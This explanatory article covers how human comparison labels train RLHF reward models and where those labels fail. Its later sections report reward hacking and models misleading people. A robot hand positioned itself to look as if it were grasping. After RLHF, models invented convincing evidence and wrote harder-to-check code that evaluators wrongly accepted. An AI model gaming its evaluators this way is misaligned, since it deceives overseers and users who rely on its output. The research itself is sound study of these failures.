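# Human comparison labels in RLHF: what they measure and where they fail

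## How pairwise comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, a person looks at two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described how two of the company's language models handle a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, might start explaining the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 after RLHF, answered in one simple sentence that people travelled to the Moon, photographed what was there and shared the pictures with everyone on Earth. Most people would immediately pick the second answer, and RLHF can train on that choice without anyone writing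 down a general rule for explaining things to small children, which few people could do.

A record of such a choice is a comparison label, and the person who makes it is a labeler. Labelers are usually paid contractors who did not write the request themselves. The user, by contrast, is the person who asks the model for something and has to deal with the answer. Because a model in training produces far more outputs than people could read, developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels. The reward model gives each output a score, and fitting raises the scores of outputs that labelers preferred and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score well. Researchers call the model in this last stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each request, or prompt.

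### Learning from video clips

Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings, mostly in small environments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent normally learns from a reward function that scores what happens at each step. They hid that function from the agent and used human choices instead.

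Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in the environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to maximize predicted reward. The second selected pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and sent them to a person to compare, prioritizing pairs on which several copies of the reward model made different predictions. The third refit the reward model to the person's answers as they arrived.

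Contractors made most of the comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen", with a line or two on what counted as good in each task. They could also mark the clips as equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues treated reward as a hidden quantity that drives the choice. Write R₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over every moment of clip 1, and R₂ for the same sum over clip 2. Then

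P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) shows that the probability depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

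Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For each label, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. It is close to zero when the model confidently predicts that choice and large when the model is confident in the other response.

People sometimes mislabel even obvious pairs. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair with a very large reward gap could add more to the loss than many correct predictions remove. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%, so the loss on a single label can't exceed about 3.

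That assumption treats labeler error as random. Random errors are equally likely to favor either clip, so they average out as labels accumulate. Systematic errors remain, because labelers who regularly misread a certain kind of clip give labels that agree with one another. The reward model then fits the misreading exactly as it would fit a real preference. The same happens when the confident tone of written answers misleads the people judging them.

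The robotics tasks and the games all had a true reward, so the researchers could check what the agent had learned. On eight robotics tasks, 700 human answers per task brought the agent close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also ran the method with synthetic labels, which always marked the clip with the higher true reward as better. Human labels were typically between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient. They did better than synthetic labels on one task, a walking robot called Ant, apparently because they also reflected the researchers' instruction that contractors should prefer a robot that was standing upright.

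Atari was harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agent learned substantially on most of the seven games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. On Qbert it never got past the first level with human labels, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. An untrained agent rarely passes another car by accident, so the true reward gives it little feedback, whereas labelers rewarded any progress towards passing.

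The better argument for the method came from a task with no reward function. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for this behavior by hand.

In one side experiment, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training and then let the agent learn from the finished reward model. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The labels were synthetic, so human error did not cause this. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of the true reward, and the policy then maximised that part. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

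Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons, even though a score from 1 to 10 would carry more information, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They report this from experience and did not measure it. They did measure how well a reward model learns from each kind of signal when the signal is perfect. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

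### From clips to written answers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations (good answers to prompts) that GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 outputs from best to worst.

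A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four outputs yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36. This produces many comparisons for little labeling work, but the pairs are far from independent, since a labeler who misjudges one of nine outputs can get up to eight pairs wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate judgments, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together. They also dropped ties, so judgments that two outputs were about equally good had no effect on training.

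For a prompt x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and r is the reward model's score. The function σ is the logistic function, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with one score for a whole answer in place of a sum over a clip. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer A 73% of the time. If the label says A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the label says B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Now add 5 to both scores:

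| Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the label says A | Loss if the label says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 6 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two rows are identical because the reward model learns only the differences between scores. Both answers in a pair may be terrible, even if one scores 7. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

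A label records which answer a labeler preferred but not how strongly, so the gap between the two answers' scores depends on how often people choose each one. If 73 labelers out of 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If 95 do, it is lowest at about 2.9. If all 100 do, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and the scores keep moving apart until something else in the training stops them. A unanimous preference for the version without a typo therefore produces a larger gap than a 60–40 split over something that matters a great deal to everyone involved.

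In practice, labelers usually compare a given answer with just one other answer, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot ranking that uses the same formula on 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With so little data on each answer, a reward model has to generalise from similar answers. The gap between its scores for answers A and B therefore reflects how often labelers chose answers like A over answers like B, and which answers count as alike depends on how the network represents text.

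Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: each answer has a single fixed value, each labeler sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between a labeler's biases on the two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Under these assumptions, any disagreement between labelers, including a lasting difference in what they want, counts as noise around one shared value.

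### Training the policy

With the reward model in place, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer y, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

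Here π is the probability the policy gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability given by the starting model, which had learned from demonstrations. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, the problem of the Pong volleys. A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those that labelers judged, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from them. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty weak. Making an answer ten times as probable as under the starting model lowers the reward by about 0.05 points.

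At this stage, the size of the gaps between scores matters because it helps determine how far the policy moves under a KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. Correct order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps.

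Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The PPO training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

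The win rate measures labelers' approval, which the training also maximised, and many of the judges had supplied the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the first 40 labelers. But both groups were contractors from the same vendors, and the researchers say they aligned the model to a specific group of people, not to human values in general.

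Two training labelers gave the same answer 72.6% of the time, and two held-out labelers 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, though the training labelers still disagreed on more than one pair in four. Most comparisons in the training data were labeled by only one contractor each, so the data seldom show where labelers disagree. The 72.6% is a different quantity from the 73% in the worked example. If all pairs were equally contested and labelers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler sides with the majority about 84% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%, which is about as well as one labeler's choice predicts another's.

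Labels may also have carried the researchers' instructions into the model's behaviour. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, and listed several factors before giving the likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

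### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers still buy human comparisons, but now use them alongside other sources of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes how professional workers often compare responses on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and how developers commonly reduce each rating to a choice between A and B before fitting the reward model. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and have another AI model choose. In mathematics and similar domains, a program can check the answer, so no one needs to judge it. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

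Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents do not make clear how much the companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection", and describes the later stages of training as aiming at the values in a written constitution. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, along with synthetic data and users' feedback, but does not break down who or what supplied the preferences. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, and through reasoning to follow the company's written policies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists AI-generated data and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It does not mention comparisons, so it is unclear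 whether OpenAI used any.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for a good answer) as the two dominant training signals for tasks where no program can check the answer. The two overlap, because comparison labels can also train a model to write rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt, and a second model uses it to choose between two answers. Both models are rewarded when that choice matches the comparison label.

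## What a comparison label measures

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence a comparison label is. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns GPT-3 to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) instead traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they do rather than what they say. For example, someone who pays for the train every morning when the bus is free reveals something about how much they value their time.

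A comparison label is better described as a stated preference than as a revealed one. Labelers do choose one output over another, but a contractor who prefers a wrong answer about a tax deadline doesn't pay the penalty, and usually isn't the person who asked. The consequences that labelers do face come from the job. Casper and colleagues point out that labelers often earn money per example, which rewards haste, and OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. If we read labels strictly as revealed preferences, they would mostly be evidence of how much labelers want to finish quickly and keep the work. Even "stated preference" is a little generous, because a label often records a guess about what somebody else would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked labelers to infer what the user had intended.

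Comparison labels resemble the data from survey choice experiments in economics. Respondents choose between hypothetical options, such as two commutes with different prices and travel times, and the researcher estimates how much each feature matters to them. With two options, the standard model is the same logistic formula as in RLHF. People may choose differently when the money is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. Economists can measure it by offering the same choice on paper and with real purchases. The logistic formula can fit both sets of choices well, so a good fit is no evidence that the gap is small. A comparable check on labels would need choices by people who go on to use the response they pick.

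### Whose preferences the labels state

The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. The labels also reflect the researchers' preferences, because the researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that started with its employees. Labelers couldn't see what a customer meant to do with an answer. The customer's aims might also conflict with those of the people using its product, for example if the customer wants users to spend as much time as possible on it.

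Ouyang and colleagues also changed what they told labelers to put first, from helpfulness to the user when labeling training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same labeler could therefore prefer one answer in training and the other in evaluation without having changed their mind about either.

For a label to show what is in a user's interest, five things have to hold:

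1. The labeler has a preference between the two outputs.
2. The preference is stable, so the labeler would choose the same way next week or under a slightly different wording.
3. Other labelers share it.
4. It is informed, meaning that the labeler knows the relevant facts.
5. It matches what is in fact good for the user.

Researchers can test the first three using only people's judgments, by asking the same person twice and by asking several people. Testing the other two requires evidence about the facts and about what happens to the user.

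### Do labelers have stable preferences?

People readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contain many such answers, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They accept that a clear difference in quality between two outputs probably elicits a stable preference, but they are concerned about value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

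People who label preference data seldom judge the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which they come close to doing so. Both contain ratings on 100-point scales, so the results apply to comparisons only by analogy. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

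Those shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Across PRISM, they estimate that 20% of similar pairs are inconsistent in the main analysis and 55% in an appendix, using the same similarity threshold. Part of the inconsistency may come from the rating scale. A person could give a faultless greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is unremarkable. Comparing two greetings doesn't require deciding what a score means.

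The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI model. The scale ran from 0 (asking about today's weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders), and the researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. People rated the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One pair was innocuous and concerned the education of Goldman Sachs executives. For the other two pairs, the shares within 15 points were 63% and 58%.

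The pair of requests with the least stable ratings concerned a nuclear reactor. One request asked for steps to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked for a plan to maximize power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. A single researcher had judged the two requests equivalent, and a reader who knows little about reactors might mistake maximizing power for normal operation. Most people's ratings stayed fairly stable across wordings, even on contentious requests, but a sizeable minority's ratings depended heavily on the wording.

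### What filtering labelers proves

Filtering out inconsistent annotators has smaller effects in Ghafouri and colleagues' detailed results than in their headline result, where it flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

The measure of an annotator's consistency on a theme such as self-harm is the variance of their ratings within that theme divided by the variance of random sets of their ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that much, because the overall mean lies midway between the means of the two halves.

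To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from.

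A change in 11% of verdicts would still matter to a developer. But the filter may be removing people who do have preferences, because the ratio measures the spread of a person's ratings across different requests and never compares two ratings of the same request. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 95 looks more consistent than someone who gives 30 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods, though the second person's view may be more considered. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Permissive ratings may also reflect a person's outlook. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower ratings, and people with more experience of online toxicity higher ones, although such traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variance.

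Filtering therefore shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings are counted. It doesn't show that the excluded people had no preference or that the remaining ones are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Repeating some items with the same labeler would be a more direct test. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget.

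### Training labelers to fit the model

Another approach is to change the assumption about how labelers choose. The Bradley-Terry model requires a quantity for people to compare, which Christiano and colleagues assumed was the total reward within each clip. People might instead judge the quality of the decisions. Buying a winning lottery ticket is a poor decision with a good outcome, so the two criteria can favor different clips.

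Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one criterion or the other. Their subjects learned a simple driving game, including how many points each event was worth, and then chose between pairs of short paths. Three interventions had different effects:

- Showing people each path's total reward, or how much it lost through poor decisions, moved their choices towards that criterion. There were about 40 people in each group.
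- Teaching people to work out the quantity themselves also had a clear effect, with 10 people per group. When the researchers then moved them to a different game, only the training on total reward carried over. The training on decision quality may have tired people out.
- Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but statistically significant effect, with nine people per group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

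Reward models fitted to the adjusted labels mostly led to better play, but not when people had already learned to add up total reward in the original game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how a person expresses their underlying reward function, not the function itself. This is almost guaranteed in their game, because the experimenters decided what earned points and taught the subjects accordingly. Written answers have no such point system. If a developer trains labelers to count factual errors, the labelers will agree more often and the reward model will predict their choices better, but the labels will then measure the number of errors. That may well be a better thing to measure, but the labelers are now applying the developer's standard instead of their own.

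The case for clearly defining the criterion is stronger when labelers are unknowingly answering different questions. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each labeler can be self-consistent, so showing them the same items again would not reveal the problem. A clear definition would at least help them judge the same thing.

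### When labelers want different things

Suppose 75% of labels favor one answer over another. Every labeler might lean towards it and choose it three times out of four. Or three quarters of the labelers might firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other. Or half might prefer it while the other half have no preference and pick at random. In each case the reward model learns the same gap between the two answers' scores, about 1.1. With a single label per comparison, a developer can't tell these cases apart.

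Because labels don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, they can also favor the less valuable one. In an example from Casper and colleagues, labelers always judge type A outputs to be worth 1. They recognize that type B outputs are worth 10 only 40% of the time, and otherwise judge them to be worth 0. A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to these labels scores A higher, by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet the average judged value of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times that of A. The labels would be the same if labelers judged B to be worth 1,000 instead of 10. Averaging numerical ratings would put B ahead, but Casper and colleagues warn that people calibrate such ratings poorly.

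The arithmetic is the same if 40% of labelers value B at 10 and the other 60% have no use for it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such differences hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is not part of the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose the information makes 80% of students one unit worse off each by wasting their time, and is worth 20 units to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 units per student on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

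Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one reward to everyone's labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. The result holds because, when the loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (apart from a small correction if the developer penalizes large scores), so an answer that wins more often must get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared.

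With only two answers, the Borda count is simply majority rule. With more, it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores Y highest, although most labelers prefer X to either alternative. Without Z, X would come first, so the winner depends partly on which other outputs the developer included. Y is arguably the better choice, since every labeler ranks it first or second. Casper and colleagues' statement that the majority wins when preferences differ is too simple when there are more than two answers.

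Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a single reward model still ranks answers by their average value if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, independently for each one. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the information matters far more to some students than to others. In general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. If the information were worth only 2 units to low-income students instead of 20, mentioning it would do more harm than good on average, but the labels would be the same.

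Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores, which is wide where labels conflict. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model, which uses a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The method detects disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how to handle it.

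### Which problems better labels could solve

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They classify the problems with human feedback and reward models as follows:

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative labelers and poor-quality feedback; labelers' harmful biases; deliberate sabotage; careless mistakes; labelers who see only part of the situation; biased selection of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; outputs that mislead people; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich and efficient kinds of feedback |
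| Reward model | The difficulty and expense of evaluating it | One person's values don't fit a reward function; one function can't represent a diverse society; wrong generalization even from correct labels; policies that exploit its errors |

They admit that the distinction is soft, and some entries fit it badly. Any method that relies on people has to trade cost against quality, and they describe the entry on a diverse society as a limitation of AI alignment in general. The distinction still helps decide what to spend money on. Better selection, clearer instructions and repeated items can reduce careless and unstable answers, but they can't make people with different needs want the same output.

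Defenders of RLHF can accept most of this and still argue that a model trained on biased stated preferences may be safe enough to be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a version of this view and agree that the effect of bad labels on finished models is an open question. InstructGPT gives the argument some support, since its appeal extended beyond the labelers who supplied its training data. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence on safety is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

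The defense assumes that errors in the labels are small compared with differences in quality that almost anyone can see. This assumption was easier to satisfy when the alternative was GPT-3, which often failed to do what the user asked. It is harder to satisfy when both outputs are competent and differ mainly in their values or in details that are hard to check. The defense also assumes that the errors don't fall mostly on people with a lot at stake, like the students who needed the grant. Finally, it assumes that training doesn't magnify the errors by teaching the model to often produce a kind of output that labelers rarely saw but consistently overrated.

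## What labelers overlook and what they reward instead

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment with human comparisons in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to labelers to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labelers judge depth. Until then, labelers didn't know how far the hand was from the object, so they could have agreed with each other perfectly and given the same answers a week later, and still been wrong. More labels would only have confirmed the mistake. Similarly, labelers comparing written answers often don't know whether a claim is true, and finding out takes time.

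### Factual errors and a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested which errors people notice and how much those errors affect their overall judgment. Their first experiment used 900 texts by four language models and by human writers: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

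- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request. Four kinds of error had no estimated effect, but they were so rare (under 1% of texts) that the experiment provides little evidence about them.

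Factual errors might have a small effect because raters don't mind them, or because raters don't see them. The second experiment suggests that not seeing them is a large part of it. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", for example, or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of the resulting outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

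| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in outputs generated without a hidden instruction, and less than a tenth as often in assertive outputs. The researchers found the fewest errors in hesitant outputs, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers found the most there. A labeler may therefore choose an assertive answer over a hesitant one, believing it is more accurate.

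The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but had little time to do it. They earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error (the second experiment left out the three rarest). People who only rated overall quality earned half as much per pair and weren't told to look anything up, so they probably missed more.

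A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each output was. Quality ratings correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Good answers may sound more confident, so these correlations don't show that confidence raises ratings. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Those asking for assertive or complex language raised quality ratings slightly, and those asking for hesitancy produced the worst-rated outputs.

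Some of these figures are uncertain. The researchers acted as the experts and knew what they were testing, and the 300 outputs were spread over five styles, or about 60 per style. The error rates they found for hesitant and assertive outputs therefore rest on roughly 6 and 14 faulty outputs, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers appears in every row, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. The participants also saw two outputs at a time but gave ratings and marks instead of choosing between them. The models date from 2023, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

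Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training on such judgments makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in size, developer and training data. InstructGPT, a partial counterexample, hedged too much, perhaps because OpenAI had told its labelers to reward humility. Instructions can weaken or even reverse labelers' preference for confidence.

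### Length and style

Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer outputs until the text started to repeat itself. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Samia Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed these preferences to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

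Reward models can learn the same tendency. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Prasann Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to users' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A policy trained on that reward model wrote long answers of lower quality.

Labelers don't always favor style, however. *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), from Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, covers more than 100,000 comparisons by participants who talked to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them. Prolific reports that participants rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, although the pooled comparisons still encourage models to flatter.

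### What happens after training

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of RLHF directly by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after the training. In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The 35 readers and 10 programmers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

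RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted as correct by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share that really were correct barely changed. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators accepted the wrong output this often:

| Task | Training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model fitted to people's judgments of single arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
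| Reading | Reward model fitted to comparison labels from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases given in the abstract as 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, the increases are 59% and 62%. Comparison labels supplied the reward only in the row for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.

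In the first row's setup, evaluators misjudged outputs, counting both correct and incorrect ones, 58.5% of the time after RLHF, up from 42.9% before and worse than random guessing. They seem to have tried just as hard, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions after RLHF, so evaluators had to rely on running tests instead of reading the program. They usually wrote only a few simple tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator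 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. For the same problem, the program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as faulty.

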